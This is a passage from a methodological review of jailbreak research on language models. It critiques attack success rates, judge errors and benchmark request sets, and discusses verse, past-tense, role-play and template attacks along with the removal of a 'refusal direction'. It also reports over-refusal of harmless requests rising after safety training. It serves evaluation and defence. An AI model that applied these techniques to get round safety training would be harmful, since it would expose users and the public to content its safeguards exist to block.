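The attacker had three times as many tries for the 88% figure as for the 69% figure, and the extra tries could account for all of the gain. If success with each set of instructions were independent of success with the others, the combined rate would have been 1 − 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31, or about 93%. The actual rate is slightly lower, so it doesn't show that role play and authority work on different kinds of requests. The average also depends on which settings the researchers include. Fifteen of the 36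 cipher settings never worked, and leaving them out would have raised the average from 16% to about 27%.

### Harmful requests that were harmless

An experiment can count tries fairly and still use the wrong requests. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods that used 160 base requests, ten for each of 16 kinds of content that AI companies' policies restrict. Between 31% and 52% of these requests succeeded with no attack at all, depending on the model. In some categories, the figure was between 80% and 94%.

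Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, so the high success rates don't necessarily mean that the models were very unsafe. Under adult content, for example, the list included questions about how to use dating apps successfully and how adult websites charge their subscribers. Answering these wouldn't break the companies' rules under any reasonable reading.

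Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. The original paper had reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break the policy for only one of the ten requests. Seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. Many requests asked whether the model could produce campaign material but named no candidate or issue, so a model could say yes and ask for details without producing anything. In the sample answers that the original researchers published, Llama 3 refused the one request that clearly violated the policy.

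Other popular lists have similar problems. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, which many jailbreak papers use, ask for bomb-making instructions, so a success on that topic can count many times over. Another list includes questions about marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places and which GPT-4 readily discussed. A third has requests for classified information about nuclear weapons, which no model should have.

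Some requests make it harder to rank attacks because they show very little about which attack is better. If a model answers a request without any attack, every attack that leaves the question intact will probably be counted as a success. If no model knows the answer, a good judge will mark every attack as a failure.

Comparisons between topics are also weak because nobody calibrates the difficulty of the requests. A model that seems more vulnerable on adult content than on hate speech may have faced easier requests about adult content.

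### How a judge's errors change the rate

Even with good requests, the judge will make mistakes. Two error rates describe them. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failures that the judge wrongly marks as successes. If α is the true success rate, and each request gets one response, then

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

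The first term counts the real successes that the judge catches, and the second counts the failures that slip through.

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make equally safe systems look different. In the example below, the true attack success rate is 50% for both systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's responses.

| | True rate (α) | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected ASR |
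|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| System B | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

For System B the calculation is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60, and for System A it is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. System B looks 14 percentage points more vulnerable only because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. Checking the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this, because it is the same for both.

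Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who noticed that their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for compliance. In the same paper, changing the judge reversed the order of two models by attack success rate. With a rule-based judge, the attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

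The same problem can affect comparisons between attacks. Gibberish strings sometimes produce rambling or invented answers, and a judge may wrongly label these as harmful more often than answers to fluent prompts. The gibberish attack would then get a higher success rate without producing more harmful answers.

Researchers who know a judge's error rates can correct for them by rearranging the formula:

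α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Both systems in the table then come out at 0.5. But the error rates have to be correct for each combination of model and attack, so people have to label a sample of responses from each one. Chouldechova and colleagues note that jailbreak studies rarely report a judge's performance separately for each target model.

### StrongREJECT

Souly and colleagues set out to build a better judge of attack success after failing to reproduce another team's result. That team had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43% of the time on GPT-4, and had published the beginning of a reply that seemed to give bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried the attack and read the full replies, the replies were mostly empty or incoherent, with no usable information about explosives.

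They concluded that many judges reward a model merely for not refusing. Their alternative, StrongREJECT, asks a language model three questions about each response: whether it refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The last two answers are on a scale from 1 to 5, which software converts to a scale from 0 to 1. The score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore always scores 0. A response that doesn't refuse and gets 4 for specificity but only 2 for being convincing scores (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5.

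StrongREJECT also comes with 313 base requests in six categories. The researchers kept only requests that the major companies' models refused and that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, so that someone could check the responses.

To test the scoring, the researchers paid people to rate 1,361 responses from four models to 60 of the requests, using 17 jailbreak methods. Five people rated each response, and the researchers took the median. The table compares several judges with these ratings. The middle column is the judge's average score minus the human average, on the scale from 0 to 1. The last column is the correlation between the judge's ranking of the jailbreaks and the human ranking, for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

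| Judge | Average error | Correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching (no refusal phrase) | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| Language model asked whether the response refuses | +0.354 | −0.291 |
| GPT-4 asked how harmful the response is | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT questions | +0.012 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained model | −0.023 | 0.900 |

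Keyword matching inflated some attacks' scores more than others, which changed their ranking. Its ranking correlated negatively with the human ranking, so the attacks it placed near the top tended to be ones that people placed near the bottom. This fits the jailbreak tax, because some of the attacks that best prevent refusals also leave little useful content in the model's answers.

StrongREJECT doesn't test whether a specific, convincing answer is correct. The correlations also come from one model, which OpenAI has long since replaced. Souly and colleagues recommend the 313 requests for comparing jailbreaks during development and warn that the set is too small to be the only measure of a model's safety.

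### Judging the responses that look like successes

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a later, much less encouraging test. People labelled 6,642 responses from four open-weight models under several attacks. The small trained version of StrongREJECT had scored every response above 0.5, which would normally count as a success, but the labellers considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22%.

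The researchers then gave four other judges an equal mix of harmful and harmless responses from this set. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier, which did well in the StrongREJECT study, correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem because they often made the same mistakes.

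These accuracies don't apply to ordinary use. The researchers removed the responses that StrongREJECT rated safe, including most of the obvious refusals, which left the judges with many difficult cases. But accuracy on responses that look like successes still matters, because those are the responses counted in an attack success rate. A judge can classify thousands of refusals correctly and still produce a misleading rate if most of the successes it reports are false.

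The paper corrects for this by multiplying each success rate by the share of flagged responses that people agreed were harmful. In one comparison, the correction moved the attack that uses random spelling changes from the highest success rate to the lowest. The correction is rough because the original rate counts requests, while the share is based on individual responses, and a request with five flagged responses is more likely to include a real success than a request with one. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

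Hughes and colleagues checked every apparent success by hand, so this doesn't overturn their results with random changes. It matters more for the comparison by He and colleagues, who used the classifier Llama Guard 4 as their judge, because false positives could account for some of the lead that random changes had after 100 calls.

### Eight attacks and three judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues showed in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026) how far the choice of judge can change a ranking. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using the same 50 AdvBench requests each time. The judges were keyword matching, the trained classifier from Huang's 2023 paper, and Qwen3 30B following the StrongREJECT instructions. A score above 0.5 from Qwen3 30B counted as a success.

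The table gives average success rates over the three models.

| Attack | Responses per request | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Prompt revised by a second model | up to 9 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Request reworded by the target model | up to 25 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
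| Layered fiction | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Gibberish string | 1 | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Prompt evolved by repeated selection | 1 | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of compliance | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Plain request | 1 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranked first under keyword matching but last under Qwen3, where it did worse than the plain request. In 31 of 50 cases, Vicuna translated the request back into English instead of answering it. Such a response contains no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts it as a success.

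Persuasion moved the other way, from seventh under keyword matching to first under Qwen3, and layered fiction rose from a tie for fourth to second. Someone who trusted keyword matching could therefore cite these experiments as support for mismatched generalization, since safety training probably covers rare languages poorly, while someone who trusted Qwen3 could cite them for the persuasion and narrative theories.

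The judges differ in which attacks they count as successful, as well as in how strict they are. For layered fiction, the classifier counted no successes in 150 cases, while Qwen3 counted 56. For translation, the classifier counted 94 and Qwen3 counted 4. On Vicuna, Qwen3 even counted more successes for persuasion than keyword matching did (100% against 92%).

The attacks in the table also had different numbers of tries, so Nguyen and colleagues changed the number of tries for two of them on Vicuna, keeping Qwen3 as the judge. Originally, layered fiction got one response per request and succeeded on 32% of requests, while rewording got five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%. With at most five responses per request for each attack, fiction succeeded on 66% and rewording on 16%. Rewording also went from five starting points to one, so the experiment can't show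 how much of the reversal came from the number of responses alone.

The researchers also sent Llama 2 each of the 50 plain requests 100 times. None had succeeded on a single try under any judge. With 100 tries, the success rate was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3. One researcher, reading the responses informally, put it at about 42%. Repetition did raise the success rate, but to less than half the keyword-matching figure.

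Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate and independent errors would count an attack as successful on 39.5% of requests after 50 tries each, even if every response was harmless. Checking a judge on single responses therefore isn't enough if the experiment will count the best of many responses to each request.

Two of the study's three models date from 2023, so its success rates are out of date. The study is also small. With 50 requests, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and nobody repeated the full experiment to see how much the results vary. Layered fiction had only one more success than the evolved prompts in 150 attempts.

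Nobody has validated Qwen3 as a judge either, and the accuracy of StrongREJECT with its original model may not carry over. Qwen3 30B also wrote the persuasive prompts that it later ranked first. It might favour answers to its own prompts, though another attack whose revisions it guided ranked only sixth. None of this plausibly explains the drop for translation from 144 successes to 4, because the reason is clear from the responses.

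### When one success is enough

Red-teamers who look for possible failures, as NVIDIA describes the job, can argue that they don't need a valid success rate. If one response contains working instructions for something dangerous, the developer can start fixing the weakness without knowing how often such responses occur.

Chouldechova and colleagues accept the reply. They describe this use of red teaming as a kind of existence proof, and aim their criticism at people who turn the results into rates and compare them. But the reply holds only if someone has read the full response and confirmed that the attack succeeded, as the Scots Gaelic case shows.

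An existence proof also can't show that one attack works better than another, and many of the theories' predictions are comparisons of this kind. If a model is vulnerable to both persuasion and encodings, a confirmed example of each doesn't show which a red-teamer should try first.

The control experiments in *Jailbroken* hold up fairly well against this criticism. Each request was tried once with the agreeable opening phrase and once with the neutral greeting, and people judged the responses, so extra tries or an automated judge can't explain the difference in success rates. With only 32 requests, the difference could still partly be luck. Rates from different papers are much harder to compare, because the number of tries, the requests and the judges may all differ.

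### What a fair ranking would require

A fair ranking would start with a written definition of success and a set of requests that match it. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking that an answer to each request would be harmful under that definition. Experimenters should also send every request without an attack, to see how much of an attack's success rate comes from requests that would have succeeded anyway.

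Each attack and the plain request would then get the same number of tries. Since the ranking can change between five calls and 100, the experimenters would report success after every number of tries up to the limit and list any calls to other models separately. They would choose each attack's settings on one set of requests and test it on another, so that nobody can pick the best of 36 settings after seeing the results.

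The judge would not help create the attacks. People would label a sample of responses for every combination of attack and model without knowing which attack produced each response. The experimenters would then use those labels to estimate the judge's error rates. Harassing text may be harmful in itself, but to label a response to a technical request, people may need to know whether the instructions would work.

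Comparing attacks also requires enough requests. If one attack's true success rate is 50% and another's is 60%, an experiment needs about 385 requests per attack for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It may need fewer if it tests both attacks on the same requests and compares the results request by request. The October 2026 study used 50 requests, which is enough to detect a collapse in success rate like that of translation but not to rank attacks with similar rates.

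Human labelling is not especially expensive. Souly and colleagues paid $2,500 to have five people rate each of 1,361 responses, or about $1.84 per response. At that price, labelling 100 responses for each combination of eight attacks and three models would cost about $4,400.

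## Why a working attack does not confirm the theory behind it

Suppose a red-teamer uses a theory to write a prompt and the prompt works, with no mistake by the judge and no unfair advantage in the number of tries. How strongly this success supports the theory depends on how likely it would have been if the theory were wrong.

### Weighing one explanation against another

Statisticians measure the strength of such evidence with a ratio:

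ratio = P(success | theory) / P(success | rival explanation)

The odds on the theory after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the success supports neither explanation over the other.

A red-teamer who believes that models will play any character might expect a persona prompt to succeed at least once in 50 tries with probability 0.90. The rival explanation is that 50 tries would have been enough without the persona. Chouldechova and colleagues sent requests to Llama 2 unchanged, 50 times each, and got a success on 83% of them, so the probability of success under the rival explanation could be 0.83. A success is then about 1.1 times as likely under the persona theory (0.90 / 0.83). Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now give the persona theory a probability of 52%.

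She would learn more by deleting the persona and running the prompt again. Suppose the shortened prompt has a 20% chance of succeeding if the persona theory is right and an 80% chance if the persistence view is right. A failure is then 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times as likely under the persona theory, so it would raise that theory's probability from 50% to 80%. A success would lower it to 20%. One failure of the shortened prompt would support her theory as much as about 17 independent successes with the original.

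Before the test, a red-teamer can write down roughly how likely the attack is to succeed under each of the two explanations. If the two probabilities are close, the result won't do much to show which explanation is right.

### Requests in verse

Poetry is a good test case because attackers used it early and researchers later measured its effect. One person Inie and colleagues interviewed in the winter of 2022–23 had got a model to explain how to raise the dead by asking for a poem about it.

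Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) put harmful requests into verse in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each a short scene that ended with an explicit instruction, and sent each poem once to 25 models from nine companies. On average, 62% of the responses were unsafe, with rates ranging from 0% for GPT-5 nano to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

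For a larger test, the team took 1,200 requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. DeepSeek-R1 rewrote each one in verse, using five of the team's poems as examples of style. Each model received both versions once. Three language models judged the responses by majority vote, and people checked a sample. The attack success rate was 8.1% in prose and 43.1% in verse.

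| Company | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

Calling the verse attack "universal" seems an overstatement, since it raised the success rate against Anthropic's models by only 3 percentage points. It lowered the rate for one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2.3% to 0.6%. Newer models have since come out, so these rates are out of date.

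The experiment is strong evidence that the rewriting raised the rate, which should otherwise have stayed near 8%. Extra attempts can't explain the rise, since each prompt got one try.

### Two theories claim the result

According to the theory of mismatched generalization, attacks written in verse work because safety training consists mostly of prose. Bisconti and colleagues lean towards this explanation, and *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) similarly links their result to safeguards that don't carry over to styles unlike instructional prose.

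The narrative theory explains the poems' success just as well. The team's poems set scenes. In the harmless sample they published, for example, a baker guards a secret oven. After such a poem, a reply that takes up its subject is a more natural continuation than a refusal.

If both theories gave a probability of 0.9 to a higher success rate in verse, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so the rise favors neither theory. The experiment's sample of about 60,000 responses makes the rise more certain but doesn't change that ratio. The differences between companies could have been more informative, but neither theory predicted in advance that verse would work so much better on DeepSeek's models than on Anthropic's.

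The verse prompts also differed from the prose in several ways. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of figurative language, metre, unusual words and narrative framing. In a follow-up, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) report that the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose. They also told DeepSeek-R1 to mask the original request and have the poem ask for practical guidance. Prose written to the same instructions might also have done better than the original prose.

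Sorokoletova and colleagues added and removed poetic devices in 30 pairs of prompts, using one model, Qwen3 14B. Adding rhyme to the prose produced seven unsafe answers, but in all seven cases the rhyme had replaced a word that typically triggers refusals. They conclude that no single device is decisive, and that odd style and softer vocabulary work together. Softer vocabulary needs neither verse nor a story, so it is an alternative explanation to both theories.

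### A test that would separate them

To separate the two theories, an experimenter could write each request in four versions of about the same length, all with the same harmful words:

| Version | Narrative theory predicts | Mismatched generalization predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Prose without a scene | Low success | Low success |
| Prose with a scene | High success | Low success |
| Verse without a scene | Low success | High success |
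| Verse with a scene | High success | High success |

The theories disagree only about the middle two rows. Suppose "high" means a probability of 0.8 and "low" means 0.2. If the prose scene succeeds and the plain verse fails, the likelihood ratio is (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.2) = 16 in favour of the narrative theory, assuming the two results are independent. The opposite pattern would favour mismatched generalization by the same factor. Supporters of mismatched generalization would have to agree beforehand that safety training covers prose stories, because otherwise they could explain a successful story as another gap in the training.

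The experimenter could also train the model to refuse harmful requests written as verse without a scene. If the poems work because of a gap in the model's training, it should then refuse most of them. If they work because of the scene, poems with scenes should mostly keep working.

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) tests an attack that turns a harmful request into a question about the past. With 20 rewrites per request, the success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 0% to 74%. Rewrites in the future tense reached only 25%, so the effect wasn't just due to rewording or repetition.

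They then trained the model on 394 past-tense requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary conversations. When the refusals made up 2% of the mix, the attack's success rate on requests not used in training fell to 24%. At 5%, it fell to zero. The model also wrongly refused more harmless but borderline requests, up from 3% to 6% with the first mix and 22% with the second, so general caution may account for part of the drop from 24% to zero.

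Mismatched generalization predicts this result. But the researchers also suggest that models may treat questions about the past as more innocent, and training on the same examples could remove that tendency too. The experiment does little to distinguish between these two explanations, even though it directly changed the supposed cause.

### Failures that nobody counts

Leaving out failures can make evidence against a theory look like evidence for it. In the earlier illustration, the red-teamer's theory predicts a success rate of 0.90 and the persistence view predicts 0.83. Suppose the persistence view is correct, and her persona prompt succeeds on 83 of 100 requests. Each success multiplies the odds on her theory by 0.90 / 0.83, or 1.08, and each of the 17 failures multiplies them by 0.10 / 0.17, or 0.59. The full record favours persistence by about 10 to 1, but the successes alone seem to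 favour her theory by more than 800 to 1.

Red-teamers can report selectively without being dishonest. Many of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed mentioned the social credit they got for posting interesting results, and a refusal is rarely interesting. If people post only their successes, every posted attack will be a success whichever theory is true, so readers learn nothing about the theory from one more post.

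Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six organised red-teaming exercises, most run by AI companies, and found no standard for what to disclose. Only three of the six led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and only one to a full set of attacks. Some testers with limited time also kept returning to topics where harmful output was easy to get. Any technique they preferred would have succeeded often, partly because the targets were easy.

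Bisconti and colleagues may also have picked the best hand-written poems from a longer list, since they label the set the "top 20". If so, 62% is too high an estimate for hand-written poems in general. The 1,200 rewritten requests avoid this problem because the team converted the whole benchmark and discarded less than 1% of the results.

### Explaining whatever happens

People can also protect a theory by adjusting it after each result. In the poetry experiment, GPT-5 gave unsafe responses to two of the 20 poems, GPT-5 mini to one and GPT-5 nano to none. Bisconti and colleagues suggested that smaller models may fail to decode the metaphors, or may refuse anything that looks odd. On the 1,200 requests, the three GPT-5 models ranked in the same order, but the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models had a higher rate of unsafe responses than the larger one (23.3% against 8.9%).

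The team's next attack showed no clear effect of model size. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 cyberpunk stories that each contained a harmful procedure. They asked models to analyse the plots using the folklorist Vladimir Propp's scheme of the recurring functions that events serve in Russian folktales. The attack succeeded 71.3% of the time across 26 models, and large models (71.8%) were only slightly more vulnerable than small ones (66.4%). This time the team suggested that the attack exploits something more fundamental than a skill that grows with size.

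Both explanations are plausible, but neither a size effect nor its absence supports an account that can explain both equally well. The team is similarly flexible with the two training theories. They attribute the poems' success mainly to mismatched generalization and the stories' success mainly to competing objectives, then add that both mechanisms probably operate in both attacks.

Changes to the model make it even easier to keep a theory, because when a prompt stops working, the attacker can say that the developer blocked that prompt and the theory still holds. Sometimes this is reasonable. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested gibberish strings made for another model, and these succeeded on 47% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% with the later GPT-4o. But if the attacker then rewrites the prompt and it works again, the cause may be the rewrite or another update to the model. The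 attacker can check by sending the old prompt, the new prompt and the plain request to the same version of the model.

### A useful rule with a wrong explanation

Red-teamers can reasonably reply that their job is to find weaknesses, and that "try it in verse" is a useful rule whether the attack succeeds because of the scene, the gap in training or the softer vocabulary.

A red-teamer can use a rule such as "try verse" without knowing why it works, as long as they apply it in conditions like those where it succeeded before and check each result. In late 2025, someone testing a DeepSeek model would have done much better with verse, while someone testing Claude Haiku 4.5 would have done slightly better with plain prose. A red-teamer could not have predicted that difference from the rule, but might have predicted it from an accurate explanation of why verse works.

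A correct explanation matters even more to someone who wants to prevent the problem. People once blamed malaria on bad air from marshes. Draining the marshes reduced the disease because mosquitoes bred there, but perfuming the air, which the bad-air theory also supported, would not have helped.

In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) studied an attack that leaves a harmful request as an unfinished sentence. They proposed that models tend to finish the sentence before they refuse, and tried to build a defence on that explanation. Unfinished requests succeeded more often than complete questions on every model they tested, and refusals usually came after the sentence had ended.

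The researchers then trained a Llama 3 model to break off mid-sentence and refuse. Their training examples covered three of nine kinds of unfinished prompt, which differ in the phrase that leads into the answer. Only one of those three became much less effective. Of the six kinds left out, one became less effective, and most of the others worked slightly better than before. On Qwen3 4B, the training increased harmful output.

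Kim and colleagues think the Llama model learned to spot particular phrases instead of unfinished requests in general. If so, the failed defence doesn't refute their explanation. But their earlier results had already shown that the explanation was incomplete, because models handled some unfinished prompts more safely than complete questions. Those prompts broke off after a hypothetical phrase or a word of correction. The researchers suggest that hypothetical wording creates psychological distance from the harmful act. Many attackers use hypothetical scenarios because they expect them to make models respond less safely.

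A developer who wants to stop the poetry attack faces the same difficulty. Training a model to refuse harmful verse might well stop attacks in verse, as the past-tense training stopped attacks in the past tense. But if softer vocabulary causes much of the effect, an attacker could succeed by using the same words in prose. Before relying on the defence, the developer should test it on attacks that the training left out, as Qi and colleagues did when they tested theirs on gibberish strings.

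## Which parts of a prompt cause success, and whether attacks share a mechanism

Attackers often credit one ingredient of a jailbreak prompt, such as the persona, with its success. Researchers have tested such claims by deleting parts of prompts. With open-weight models, they have also recorded what changes inside the model when an attack works, and interfered with those changes.

### Taking role-play prompts apart

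For *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote four role-play prompts, set in an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise and a historical case study. Each prompt has three parts besides the harmful request. The persona gives the model a professional role, such as colonel or threat analyst, and an assignment. The scenario presents the request as something that happens in that setting. The closing instructions describe the report the model should write and set rules for it.

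Each part can be present or absent, so a prompt has eight versions, from the bare request to the complete role play. The researchers put 457 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench into every version of all four prompts and sent them to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. Removing a part did not change the request or the wording of the other parts. The researchers used language models to classify each response as a refusal, harmful compliance or neither.

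The researchers also wrote a twin for each request, with the same topic, grammatical form and output format but no harmful goal. They used the twins to check whether a prompt still got useful answers to harmless questions, and to help measure how a model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests.

The table gives averages for all the models except Qwen3.

| Parts added to the request | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
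|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

No part of the prompt raised harmful compliance much on its own. If the parts' separate effects had added up, the complete prompt would have reached about 35%, but it reached 80%. With Qwen3 included, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4.

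This is bad news for the simplest persona theory, which predicts a large effect from the persona alone. It added less than 4 points.

The 12.4 points understate the persona's contribution, though, because the other two parts had already produced a high rate and left less room for improvement. In the averages without Qwen3, the persona added 31.2 points when only the scenario was present and 24.5 when only the instructions were. A fairer measure averages its effect over all six orders in which someone could add the three parts. The persona comes first in two of those orders, last in two, and second in the other two, so its average contribution is

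(2 × 3.7 + 31.2 + 24.5 + 2 × 14.4) / 6 ≈ 15 points

The same calculation gives about 24 points for the scenario and 27 for the instructions. The persona therefore accounts for a little under a quarter of the 66-point rise.

The effect may also be small because the roles in this study were all respectable professions. Lu and colleagues placed the ordinary Assistant near the professional end of their axis, so turning it into a threat analyst may not change it much. Chowdhury and colleagues' results count against the idea that any persona will work, but they don't show how well a malicious one would work alone.

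The study also gives little support to other explanations based on a single part of the prompt. The scenario alone, which should drive success under the narrative theory, added 5.4 points, and the instructions alone, which should drive it under the theory of competing objectives, added 12.5. This may be because a request with a role but no task, or a task but no setting, still looks much like a plain harmful one.

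Refusal rates again did not reflect a difference in harmful compliance. Models refused prompts with a scenario and a persona as often as prompts with a scenario and instructions. But harmful compliance was 15 points higher with the instructions, perhaps because the instructions asked for a detailed report.

### How far to trust the component scores

The judges marked 9,302 of the 58,496 responses as uncertain, including 8,001 they had labeled as harmful compliance. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated what would happen if every uncertain label, and every label of "neither", were wrong in the most damaging way. The scenario's effect would fall from 38.4 to 9.9 points and the instructions' effect from 53.7 to 17.9, so both would still be positive. The persona's effect could be anywhere between −26.5 and +46.3. Errors that bad are unlikely, but nobody checked a representative sample of the labels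 by hand, so the evidence for the persona's contribution is much weaker than for the other two.

In a separate test on Llama, the researchers combined the scenario and instructions of the security-exercise prompt with harmless twins of the harmful requests. The judge still labelled 31% of the responses as harmful, compared with about 72% for the harmful requests. A prompt that asks for a report on an attack may produce some dangerous-looking material whatever the request, and the judge would count that as a success.

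The researchers didn't replace the parts they removed with neutral text of the same length, so some of each part's effect could come from making the prompt longer. They also tested only four prompts of their own, on fairly small models that newer ones have since replaced. The finding that the parts depend on one another will probably hold up better than any of the percentages.

### A technical disguise

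*BreakFun* (Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas, 2025) tested the parts of a very different attack, which disguises a harmful request as a technical exercise. The prompt opens with an innocent framing, gives the model a structured template to fill in, and asks for long step-by-step reasoning. The attack succeeded 89% of the time on average across 13 models, but only 25% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The researchers then removed or changed one part at a time and tested each version on Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 12B.

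| Version of the attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 94% |
| No innocent framing | 86% |
| One general template for all topics | 74% |
| No step-by-step reasoning | 72% |
| Template with neutral labels | 66% |
| No template | 35% |

Removing the template lowered success by 59 points, while removing the innocent framing lowered it by only 8. An attacker might well have credited the framing, since it supplies the excuse for asking. When the researchers kept the template but gave its fields neutral labels, models often still filled it in, but with harmless content. The template therefore seems to have kept the models working on the exercise, while the labels influenced what they wrote.

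These labels are more reliable than those in the role-play study, because three people independently classified all the responses, and the automated judge agreed with them 97.5% of the time. But Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas didn't test each part alone or in every combination. In the role-play study, removing one of the three parts from the complete role play reduced harmful compliance by 14 to 30 points, while adding one to the bare request raised it by only 4 to 13. The effect of a part depended on which others were present, so the innocent framing in BreakFun might matter more in a prompt without the template.

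Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas think the attack works because models prioritize following a complicated structure over noticing harm. This is a version of competing objectives, but mismatched generalization could explain the same figures. Deleting parts of the prompt shows which text matters, but not how it affects the model.

### Reading and editing a model's activity

To find out, researchers examine the model's internal activity. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, each list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers look for patterns in these lists that correlate with, for example, whether the model is about to refuse.

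A simple method is to send the model many harmful requests and many harmless ones, average the activity for each group, and subtract:

r = average activity on harmful requests − average activity on harmless requests

The result, r, is a direction, like the Assistant Axis. To measure how strongly the activity h for a new prompt points in that direction, researchers scale r to length 1 and calculate ⟨h, r⟩ by multiplying the corresponding numbers in h and r and adding the products.

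They can also edit the activity while the model runs. To remove the direction, they subtract the part of h that lies along it:

h ← h − ⟨h, r⟩ r

To strengthen it, they add a multiple of r instead. Another kind of edit copies activity recorded during one prompt into the processing of another.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the numbers a model computes internally to predict something, such as whether an attack will succeed. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

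A reading can show that a signal rises and falls with refusals, but something else might cause both. An edit, like the one Lu and colleagues made along their axis, is a better test, though a large edit can also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the signal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) gives an example from attacks that supply the beginning of the model's reply. One large edit restored refusal 100% of the time, but a control edit using activity from harmless prompts did the same. A narrower edit, limited to a signal for harm, restored refusal more often than a random edit of the same size. Even so, random edits could account for a third to a half of one measured effect.

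### A single direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied these methods to 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction that largely controlled whether it refused. Removing that direction made the models far more likely to comply with harmful requests. A simple, permanent change to the weights could nearly eliminate refusals.

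They also did a preliminary study of Zou and colleagues' gibberish strings and concluded that the strings suppress the same direction. If persona prompts and gibberish both weaken the same refusal signal, they may work through the same final step, even though they look different to the people who write them.

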